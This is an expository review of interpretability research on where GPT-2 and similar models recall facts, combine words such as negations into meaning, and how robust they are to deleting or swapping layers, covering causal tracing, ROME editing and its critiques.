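The noise in the main experiment had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. When Meng and colleagues used a third as much noise, the total effect was so small that the indirect effects were hard to tell apart. They saw the same pattern with two other kinds of noise, one uniform and one matched to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, though the effects were smaller. The pattern also held when they corrupted the token after the subject along with the subject itself.

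A drawback of strong noise is that it gives the model starting vectors unlike any it received in training. A replication on GPT-2 XL, posted on the Alignment Forum, found that stronger noise makes the traces look sharper, and that at very low or very high noise levels, restoring some vectors can make the correct answer less likely. Its author saw no principled way to choose the level. For GPT-J, Hase and colleagues report a noise standard deviation of 0.094, nearly four times the 0.025 that Meng and colleagues report.

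Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect in GPT-2 XL, which is evidence that no single MLP retrieves the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten of these outputs at a time, from four layers below the stated layer to five above it. This limits the method's precision, because ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL, 36% of GPT-J and 83% of GPT-2 small.

Windows can also move a peak towards the middle. A window centred near the first layer is cut off, so it covers fewer layers and tends to have a smaller effect. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a ten-layer window in GPT-J restores only layers 1 to 5 when centred on layer 1, but layers 1 to 10 when centred on layer 5. When they used smaller windows, the peaks for individual facts shifted towards the first and last layers.

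This can't explain the average peak in GPT-2 XL, because a window centred on layer 17 is far from both ends of the model. It is a more serious problem for shallow models, where a ten-layer window could produce a peak in the middle even if small effects were spread evenly across the layers.

### Other sizes and newer models

Meng and colleagues also found large effects for MLPs at the last subject token in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, but the layers with the strongest effects differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, attention in the first layers also mattered at that position. They suggest this is because these models have fewer layers over which to gather the subject's name.

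The evidence for GPT-2 small is limited. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) traces two facts, the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods played. It reports that the traces point to the MLPs in layers 0 to 5, at relative depths of 0.08 to 0.50, and that the link between athlete and sport already seems to be present after the first MLP. Two examples of the same relation can't establish a general pattern, but they don't support a distinct middle stage in the smallest model.

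*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the tracing on four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and can attend to text on both sides. All four have an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, dominated by attention. The early peak is weaker in LLaDA and Dream, but it is still present even though every token of a name can attend to the whole name. The restriction to earlier tokens in models like GPT-2 therefore can't fully explain why the last subject token matters.

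The roles of MLPs and attention in recalling facts are less consistent across model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs matter most in GPT-style models, while attention contributes more than MLPs in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to whether MLPs or attention retrieve facts in other families, even where retrieval happens at a similar depth.

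### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing shows which vectors are enough to restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that movement in GPT-2 XL on 1,209 prompts that the model completes correctly. They found similar results in GPT-J.

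Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked it selectively. An attention head computes its weights as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

where $QK^\top$ holds a score for each pair of positions, $d_h$ is the size of the head's vectors and $M$ is a mask. Setting $M_{rc} = -\infty$ makes the weight from position $r$ to position $c$ zero. Geva and colleagues did this for all heads in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, since information could otherwise take the same route one layer earlier or later.

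Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Part of the reduction occurs because the model performs worse when it can't attend to the first token, whatever that token is. When the first token was left accessible, blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability by up to 40%, and the effect of blocking the relation still peaked in earlier layers.

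From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues infer three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** MLPs in the early and middle layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. **Relation.** Attention brings information about the relation, such as "is in downtown", to the last token of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in the upper half of the model uses the relation to select the right attribute from the subject's vector, and writes it at the last token.

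To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured the share of these that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rises with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token vectors before the first layer.

Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token reduced this share, measured at layer 40, by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Removing ten MLPs at once may also cause some general damage, but the larger effect of removing MLPs agrees with what Meng and colleagues found by freezing.

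The logit lens probably makes enrichment look later than it is. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens include "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" by layer 35. But in causal tracing, the average effect is strongest near layer 16, and Geva and colleagues found an MLP neuron in layer 4 that promotes "Hockey" and "NHL" for another player, Brett Hull.

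An attention output at the end of the prompt counts as extracting the answer if its top token is the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention outputs to 30.2%. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy the subject's strongest attribute.

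Attention weights may store some of the facts. In 30.2% of the extractions, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject to the answer. They found these mappings in the same kind of matrix that Elhelo and Geva later used for whole relations. The mappings occur in 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 (relative depths of 0.50 to 0.94).

Recall in GPT-2 XL therefore extends over most of the model's depth. For the Space Needle, MLPs in roughly the first half add information about the building at the "le" position, and attention from about the middle onwards moves information about the city to the "downtown" position. As in the "plasma" text, the layer one identifies depends on the position one examines.

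### Facts and memorised text

GPT-2 XL can also complete some texts without using their meaning. For example, it can predict "uk" after ".co." because that string appeared so often in its training data. If the model retrieved such strings at the same depth as facts, that depth would reveal little about where it processes meaning.

The Alignment Forum replication compared about 40 prompts of three kinds. For each prompt, its author added noise to one token, restored one residual stream vector at a time, and looked for the layers at which the useful information moves from the noised token to the last token:

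| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers of the transition | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that are not ordinary English | ".co.uk", digits of pi | 7–13 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Set phrases in English | "Make America Great Again" | 15–22 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Facts | "Elon Musk was born in South Africa" | 25–35 | 0.52–0.73 |

The range for facts agrees with the attention peak that Meng and colleagues found around layer 32. The transitions come earlier for memorised text, which suggests that GPT-2 XL doesn't transfer information this late for every prompt. The author's explanation is that the model builds up a richer representation of a word over many layers, and attention collects the information once it is available.

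But the comparison doesn't isolate meaning. Memorised strings are easier for the model to predict, and the fact prompts tend to have more words between the noised token and the end. The author checked some examples and found that distance had little or no effect on the timing, but could not separate the effect of memorisation from that of ease. The noise was also about five times as strong as in the original experiment. A larger set of facts and phrases that the model predicts with equal confidence would be a better test.

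### Does editing confirm the location?

To test whether the MLPs they had located store facts, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering one matrix in one MLP. This matrix, $W$, is the second in the MLP and turns the neuron activations $k$ into the output $v = Wk$. One can think of $k$ as a key that identifies the Space Needle and $v$ as the stored information about it.

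ROME first computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token over several short texts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its completions of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. Finally it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

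Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common. Including it keeps changes to other stored associations small.

Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL (counting from 0), at a relative depth of 0.40. In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for practically all the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in layers near the causal tracing peak. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in these layers store the facts.

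Hase and colleagues tested that inference fact by fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J at layers from 1 to 28 and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. When they compared edits across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

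The contrast between those two percentages is misleadingly large. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the failure of edits at layer 28, which left little else for tracing to predict. But the result still holds for paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues obtained a similar result in GPT-2 XL, with edits at 14 layers and windows of ten.

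They also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. The last task had the strongest link with tracing in GPT-J, but even there the tracing effect added at most 3.2 points.

Many of the 652 facts had their tracing peak outside layers 4 to 9, the range that some editing methods use for GPT-J. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. An average profile with one clear peak can therefore combine facts with quite different profiles, which weakens the idea that factual recall happens at a fixed layer.

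Hase and colleagues think causal tracing identifies which vectors carry the information, while editing shows where a change can override it, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. The researchers also credit tracing with identifying the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

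Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why editing works in many layers, but not why it works near the bottom and far up the model. The conjecture also weakens their own confirmation, because if a new fact can go into any of these layers, successfully inserting one at layer 18 doesn't show that the old fact was there.

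*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more formal reason for caution. If patching an MLP's neuron activations along a single direction makes the model switch from one fact to another, then some rank-one edit to the MLP's output matrix causes the same change in the MLP's output at that token. The success of such an edit therefore adds little evidence beyond the success of the patch. Both show that later layers respond to a suitable vector from this MLP, but not that the MLP normally produces it.

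The same problem applies to behaviours other than factual recall. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case where edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

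Researchers still use averaged traces to choose where to edit. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) selects layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLPs and freezing the attention parts differ most. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because a range of layers can work well on average even if the trace of a single fact doesn't help to choose a layer within that range. But their objection means that ROME can't be used as independent confirmation of where GPT-2 stores facts. The freezing experiment doesn't rely on editing, so it remains the better evidence that MLPs in the lower and middle layers help to retrieve facts.

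## Where does GPT-2 combine words into meaning?

GPT-2 can recall the city of the Space Needle from its weights, but to process "The movie was not good", it has to combine "not" with "good" in some layer as it reads the sentence. Hatua tested whether GPT-2 small combines words in its middle layers. The hypothesis, "Middle Layer Concentration", was that the effects of context on sentiment peak in layers 4 to 8, counting from 0. Hatua rejected it because no kind of context had its peak effect in layers 4 to 7. But the published numbers are consistent with a large contribution from the middle layers, and other studies of negation in GPT-2 place the combination in the first half of the model.

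### Hatua's patching experiment

Hatua trained a linear probe on the final layer of GPT-2 small to tell positive from negative text, and the probe classified 95% of held-out examples correctly. Hatua then patched activations between two sentences that differ in sentiment, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probe's probability changed. The experiment doesn't measure the model's next-word predictions, so the results show what a probe can read from the final layer, which isn't necessarily what GPT-2 uses.

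Hatua first tested single words by swapping a positive word for a negative one and patching the activations at that word. Patching had the strongest average effect in layers 0 to 3, with a peak at layer 0. Across 2,000 pairs, patching the sentiment word had a larger effect than patching other words in the same sentence. The effects also varied little between contexts in layers 0 to 3 (0.038 on the paper's measure) and much more in layers 4 to 11 (0.356). Hatua concludes that the early layers register a word's sentiment regardless of its context. The greater variation from layer 4 onwards suggests that context matters more there, but an average over eight layers can't show whether this begins in the middle layers or near the end.

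The second part uses 8,000 pairs of sentences with 14 kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example | Peak layer (from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong words | "incredible" → "abysmal" | 11 |
| Medium words | "fine" → "bad" | 11 |
| Swap after an intensifier | "utterly wonderful" → "utterly awful" | 11 |
| Simple negation | "nice" → "not nice" | 11 |
| Intensified negation | "was quite outstanding" → "wasn't quite outstanding" | 11 |
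| Sarcasm | "Perfect, amazing weather" → "Perfect, decent weather" | 11 |
| Multiple intensifiers | "utterly very adequate" → "just adequate" | 11 |
| Conditional or actual | "would have been outstanding if not for" → "was outstanding despite" | 11 and 1 |
| Double negation | "wasn't bad at all" → "wasn't good at all" | 1 |
| Intensity flip | "extremely spectacular" → "only slightly spectacular" | 1 |
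| Domain | "horror movie was haunting" → "romantic comedy was haunting" | 2 |
| Intensity variation | "incredibly pleasant" → "a bit pleasant" | 2 |
| Comparison | "better than expected" → "worse than expected" | 0 |
| Position on a scale | "pleasant" → "horrible" | 0 |

The paper describes 14 kinds of change but reports results for 15, apparently because "conditional or actual" is on both the late and the early list. It gives two figures for the share that peaks at layer 11: 57% (eight of 14) and 53% (eight of 15). The discrepancy doesn't affect the hypothesis, since no kind peaks in the middle on either count.

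A more important inconsistency is between the early peaks and Hatua's report that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three strongest for 13 of the 15 kinds. A kind's peak layer must be among its three strongest, so if six or seven kinds peak in layers 0 to 2, the two results can't both be true on the same measure. Comparisons, for example, are listed as peaking early but also given as an example of processing at layer 11. Only the domain pairs fit both statements, with a peak at layer 2 and layers 2, 3 and 4 as the strongest. The early peaks are therefore doubtful, and so is the paper's claim of a split between early and late processing.

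### How much of the effect is in the middle?

Hatua also added up the effects of each layer over the whole test set. Layers 0 to 3 account for 15% of the total, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 8 to 11 for 46%. An even split would give each group 33%, so the middle third is above average even though nothing peaks there. Most of the increase comes between the early and middle layers.

The result also depends on whether layer 8 is classed as a middle layer, as in the hypothesis, or a late one, as in the shares. The layer totals rise steadily with depth, so layer 8 must have between 9.8% and 11.5% of the total. With layer 8 included, the middle layers have about half of the total effect, compared with the 42% they would have if the effect were spread evenly over the twelve layers.

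We would also expect a steady rise simply because each patch is closer to the probe. If the probe reads the last token's position, replacing the residual stream there after the last layer gives the probe exactly the vector from the other sentence, so the effect is as large as it can be. After an earlier layer, the same replacement transfers only the information that has already reached that position, and later layers can still bring in information about the original sentence from other positions. Patching after a late layer can therefore have a large effect even if that layer does not combine any words.

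One can work out what shares this would produce. Assume that the effect of a patch is proportional to the information about the sentence's sentiment that has reached the probe's position by that layer. The first four rows are invented cases:

| When the information arrives | Layers 0–3 | Layers 4–7 | Layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at layer 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Evenly over layers 4–7 | 0% | 38% | 62% |
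| Evenly over all twelve layers | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| Evenly over layers 8–11 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hatua's result | 15% | 39% | 46% |

If the patches worked this way, the reported shares would fit a gradual arrival over the whole model better than one concentrated in the last third. The middle's share would be slightly larger than in an even spread.

It is unclear whether the patches worked this way. The paper doesn't specify which positions the second part patched, whether it replaced the whole residual stream or the output of one part of a layer, or which position the probe reads. Replacing the whole stream at every position would have had the same effect at every layer, so that can't be what happened. In the negation pairs, "not nice" has one more token than "nice", so the positions after it don't line up, and the paper doesn't explain how the positions were matched.

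The strongest reason to doubt the late peaks comes from Hatua's own data. Replacing "incredible" with "abysmal" only swaps one word for another, with no context to integrate. Such swaps have their largest effect at layer 0 in the first part of the study but at layer 11 in the second, probably because the two parts patched different positions. Since simple negation peaks at the same layer as a plain swap, its peak is not good evidence that GPT-2 combines "not" with the next word at layer 11. The experiment counts against a distinct peak in the middle layers, but it doesn't establish that the late layers combine the words.

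### Negation and the sentiment direction

Another way to look for the combination is to track the sentiment of the negated word. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for one direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words. They took the vectors at the adjectives in short, templated film reviews and fitted a direction $d$ by several methods. The simplest method draws $d$ from the centre of one cluster of adjectives to the centre of the other. The projection $h \cdot d$ measures how positive or negative the sentiment in a vector $h$ is.

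To test whether the output depends on this direction, they replaced only the component along it. With $d$ scaled to length 1, a vector $h$ from one text and the corresponding vector $h'$ from a text with the opposite sentiment, the patch is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (h' \cdot d)\,d$$

In Pythia-1.4b, this change at a single layer reversed the model's judgement on 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The direction came from the template alone, so it seems to capture a fairly general sense of sentiment.

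Tigges and colleagues followed each word's projection onto a sentiment direction through the layers of GPT-2 small in "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." The projections for "fail" and "doubt" start negative and become positive after a few layers, while the projection for "like" changes from positive to negative. In 27 similar examples, the sign at the negated word had changed by the tenth layer in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on how they fitted the direction. This indicates that GPT-2 small has combined the word with its negation by that layer.

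Some neurons suggest that the process starts much earlier. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron in layer 3 (counting from 0) that responds to "hesitate" after a negation, one in layer 5 that responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 that responds to "but" after "not bad". They traced the inputs of the "hesitate" neuron by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". The MLP in layer 2 also contributes, partly through a neuron that responds to "not" and similar words.

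This is the most detailed account in these studies of GPT-2 combining two words, and the combining happens entirely in the first third of the model. Tigges and colleagues call these neurons anecdotal examples and don't show how much the model's output depends on them. Other negations may take more layers.

Two studies from 2026 also find that negation has its main effects well before the last layers. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) patched activations layer by layer and found the largest effects on the model's sensitivity to negation around layers 4 and 5, with smaller or mixed effects in deeper layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so these are at relative depths of 0.42 and 0.50 in the 12-layer model. A few attention heads in the same layers account for much of the effect. This contradicts Hatua's finding of a peak at layer 11 for simple negation, though the two studies measure different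 outcomes.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that in large language models, attention in the early layers moves information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase, and that later layers play little role. It also reports that just adding a "not" direction to the phrase can't explain how models understand negation. Moving information about "not" to the phrase may therefore be only the first step in combining their meanings.

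### From the sentiment word to the answer

Sentiment also has to move from the words that express it to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Tigges and colleagues traced this route in GPT-2 small for reviews of the form "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They identified nine attention heads in layers 6 to 11, counting from 0. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie". Heads in layers 8 and 9 then copy it from there to the last token, while others in layers 9 to 11 copy it to the last token directly from the adjective and verb.

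Patching this set of heads at the adjective and verb positions reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words in 97% of cases. When the patch changed only the sentiment direction, the preference reversed in 58.3% of cases.

The reviews contain no negation, and their adjective and verb always agree, so there is little context to integrate. The late heads still have an effect, as one would expect if the effect of Hatua's word swaps peaks late because sentiment takes many layers to reach the probe. That delay would also explain why different studies can find the same negation early at the negated word and late at the end of the sentence.

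In Pythia-2.8b, the same team found that commas and full stops store sentiment too. On real film reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every position reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. An experiment that patches only the sentiment words would miss the sentiment stored at punctuation.

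Tigges and colleagues fitted the sentiment direction on template reviews and tested it on real ones. It worked best near the middle of GPT-2 small and several Pythia models. They speculate that models form abstract concepts there. But the test shows only where one direction works for both kinds of text. The model could have established the sentiment of a phrase several layers earlier, using different directions for template and real reviews.

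A second test used the clusters of adjectives to classify adverbs in sentences about a traveller. Accuracy in GPT-2 small is 50.0% at the input, peaks at 84.2% after the sixth of 12 layers and falls to 31.6% after the last. In GPT-2 medium it peaks at 94.7% after the eleventh of 24 layers. Both peaks are in the middle third, but accuracy changes erratically between layers. It is only 57.9% one layer before the peak in GPT-2 small, and drops to 65.8% one layer after the peak in GPT-2 medium. The scores are multiples of 1/38, which implies only 38 test sentences, so the exact layer of each peak means little.

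### Merging tokens into words and phrases

Negation is only one way of combining words. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested composition more broadly in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, using eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. The models had to name the term that matched a definition, a synonym of a given word, or a more general term for a given word, such as "animal" for "cat".

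The test replaces the separate vectors of a word's or phrase's tokens with a single vector and then lets the model continue. If a unit extends from position $s$ to position $e$, one version of the method uses the average

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{i=s}^{e} h_\ell(i)$$

Other versions take the sum, the largest value in each dimension, or the last token's vector. The reasoning is that if the model has already formed a representation of the whole unit, merging its tokens should do little harm. Aljaafari and colleagues applied the method at various depths, using only examples that the model had originally answered correctly. For the two GPT-2 models without fine-tuning, averaging reduced accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

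| Task | Merged units | Model | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term from definition | Words | Small | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Term from definition | Words | Large | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Term from definition | Phrases | Small | 94 | 88 | 79 | 45 |
| Term from definition | Phrases | Large | 90 | 78 | 42 | 24 |
| Synonym | Words | Small | 99 | 99 | 94 | 7 |
| Synonym | Words | Large | 98 | 98 | 28 | 2 |
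| More general term | Words | Small | 100 | 99 | 91 | 6 |
| More general term | Words | Large | 99 | 99 | 30 | 0 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the depth of the models, with no particular layer responsible for it. Their results are evidence against an early stage that turns tokens into finished words and phrases, but they don't show an even spread. For the synonym and general-term tasks, most of the change comes between 25% and 75% depth in GPT-2 large and in the last quarter in GPT-2 small.

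Part of the decline in damage with depth is mechanical, as with Hatua's patches, but in the opposite direction. Merging vectors in an early layer disrupts everything that later layers do with them. At the last layer, the prediction depends only on the last position, so merging tokens elsewhere can no longer affect it. The damage would therefore shrink towards the end even if composition had finished halfway through the model.

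The small drops for words in definitions are also weak evidence that GPT-2 has formed word-level units. Most words in a definition are already single tokens for GPT-2, so merging shortens these prompts by only 3% on average, compared with about 27% for the other two tasks. The models also answered few questions correctly to begin with. GPT-2 small answered only 2.6% of the synonym questions correctly, which leaves about 200 examples.

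Merging could also harm the model just by producing unfamiliar activations. To test this, Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls on fine-tuned models. In GPT-2 large, merging the tokens of each real word at 25% depth left accuracy at 92.3%, while merging random groups of tokens reduced it to 37.0%. If the random groups were of similar size, this suggests that GPT-2 treats the tokens of a word as a unit to some degree. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original length made little difference, so the change in length is probably not the problem.

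Another control repeated the merged vector at each of the unit's original positions instead of shortening the text, and accuracy fell to 9.7%. This is puzzling because most words in the definitions have only one token, and the control should not change those words. The drop may come from how the control works rather than from how GPT-2 represents words, so it is hard to use as evidence about composition.

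### Why a model might delay composition

Aljaafari and colleagues propose that next-token training encourages models to postpone combining tokens, which they call deferred integration. Let $Y$ be the next token and $R_\ell(X)$ the model's representation of the text after layer $\ell$. The information that this representation contains about the next token is

$$I(Y; R_\ell(X)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R_\ell(X))$$

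where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Training reduces the uncertainty that remains after the last layer, $H(Y \mid R_L(X))$, and sets no separate target for earlier layers. Tokenisers also tend to avoid redundancy between neighbouring tokens. Merging two tokens early would then lose information that the model might need later, so it has a reason to keep them apart and combine them gradually.

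This explains why early merging does so much damage, but it doesn't predict where composition happens. Training adjusts every layer's weights to improve the final prediction, so an early layer will learn to combine "not" and "good" if that helps later layers. The residual stream also lets a model add a combined meaning at one position while keeping the original tokens at the others. A model that composed phrases early could still fail the merging test, because later layers might need the separate tokens too.

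### Finding a word from its definition

In an earlier study, *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, the same team (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024) used causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had applied to facts. The team fine-tuned GPT-J to name a word from its definition, then added noise to each of 818 definitions and recorded which layers had the ten largest effects for each one.

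| Restored activations | Layers most often among the strongest (from 0) | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, ten layers at a time | 0, 3 and 4; 17 to 19 | 0.04–0.18; 0.64–0.71 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers at a time | 16 to 18 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Residual stream, one vector at a time | From 21 upwards | 0.79–1.00 |

The 2024 study interprets the early MLP effects as the processing of individual words and the later ones as the integration of those words into a concept. For "the boundary of a surface", which defines "edge", the strongest MLP effect is at "boundary", which is almost enough to identify the answer by itself. When no word in the definition is closely related to the answer, the model has to combine more words, and the effects shift to the last tokens and to higher layers.

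The residual stream result is weak evidence about composition, because almost all of the strongest effects are at the last token in the upper layers, just before the answer. The attention result is more informative, since it excludes what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Its depth is close to 0.69, the depth of the attention peak for facts in GPT-2 XL. But each restoration covers ten of the 28 layers, so the method can't distinguish the middle third from the layers just above it. The team found similar patterns in a Spanish version of GPT-J, so the result doesn't seem to depend on English.

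### Separating computing from carrying

A better test of Hatua's hypothesis would patch what each layer adds, $a_\ell(i)$ and $m_\ell(i)$, instead of the whole residual stream $h_\ell(i)$. Tigges and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for the reviews without negation. The residual stream mattered at the adjective and verb, which carry the sentiment, while attention outputs mattered only at the second "movie", where heads write a copy of it. The same comparison on negated sentences could show which layers add anything after the negated word's sentiment has changed.

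Even a layer's own output may contain a combined meaning that it copied from elsewhere. To detect this, one could use four sentences of equal length, ending in "very good", "not good", "very bad" and "not bad". For any activation $u$ at a given position, such as the output of one MLP, define

$$I(u) = u_{\text{not good}} - u_{\text{very good}} - u_{\text{not bad}} + u_{\text{very bad}}$$

$I(u)$ is zero unless the effect of "not" on $u$ depends on which adjective follows. If subtracting $I(u)$ from the activation in the "not good" run makes the model's output more positive, then the output depends on the combined meaning in that activation.

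One could locate where the model combines words by looking for layers whose outputs have a large $I(u)$ when the vectors they read have almost none. Checking what a layer reads excludes heads that only move the combined meaning to another position, because their input already contains it. If Hatua is right that the late layers integrate negation, the first layers to meet this test should be among layers 8 to 11. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues found suggest that, for at least some words, the first would be among layers 1 to 3.

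## What happens when middle layers are removed or reordered?

Removing any one of GPT-2's middle layers leaves its top prediction unchanged for most tokens. This can happen even if the middle layers do most of the model's semantic processing, partly because many next tokens depend little on meaning, and partly because other layers can supply much of what the missing layer would have added.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

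In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) took trained models and, without retraining them, either deleted one layer, so that its input went straight to the next layer, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They studied 16 models from five families: GPT-2 (all four sizes), Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Their most detailed deletion and swap results are for GPT-2 and Pythia, on a million tokens of varied text.

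One of their measures is the share of tokens for which the altered model has the same top guess as the intact one. Another is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. If the intact model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and "Tacoma" 0.1, while the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top prediction is "Seattle" in both cases, so the first measure shows no change, but the divergence is 0.33 bits.

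The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top guesses. This range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also very damaging in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Belrose and colleagues had already found that only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

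In the layers between, swaps did less harm than deletions. Write $u_\ell(h)$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds when its input is $h$. Starting from the same $h$, the normal and swapped orders give

$$h + u_\ell(h) + u_{\ell+1}\big(h + u_\ell(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad h + u_{\ell+1}(h) + u_\ell\big(h + u_{\ell+1}(h)\big)$$

If neither layer responds to what the other adds, both expressions equal $h + u_\ell(h) + u_{\ell+1}(h)$. A harmless swap therefore suggests that two neighbouring layers work largely independently, but it doesn't show that either is unimportant.

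The share of unchanged guesses is also a poor measure of how much a layer contributes to processing meaning, because it averages over all tokens. Many tokens in ordinary text are function words or the second halves of words, which a model can often predict from grammar and spelling. A layer whose deletion changed only 10% of the guesses would still be important for meaning if most of those guesses depended on meaning.

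Comparisons between models also need care, because one layer is 8.3% of the layers in GPT-2 small but 2.1% of those in GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with Pythia 1.4B, which has about as many parameters but half as many layers. After each swap, they measured how similar the outputs of the attention parts and MLPs were to those in the intact model. This similarity changed more smoothly with depth in GPT-2 XL, and the attention parts in its second half looked more redundant.

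They offer two hypotheses. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, and GPT-2 XL has more layers, so each can make a smaller change. The two models also differ in that Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements into a hypothesis that language models work in four stages:

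| Stage | Approximate place | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention mostly to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of the text's meaning | Probes for word sense improve; the logit lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens becomes more certain; more neurons promote particular tokens |
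| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove unsuitable candidates | More neurons suppress particular tokens; MLP outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues identified attention heads that help assemble words in the first stage. In Pythia 2.8B, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of words such as "refurbishments" to the last piece. The damage from deleting the first layer is weaker evidence for this stage, because they regard that layer as an extension of the input vectors, and without it all later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training.

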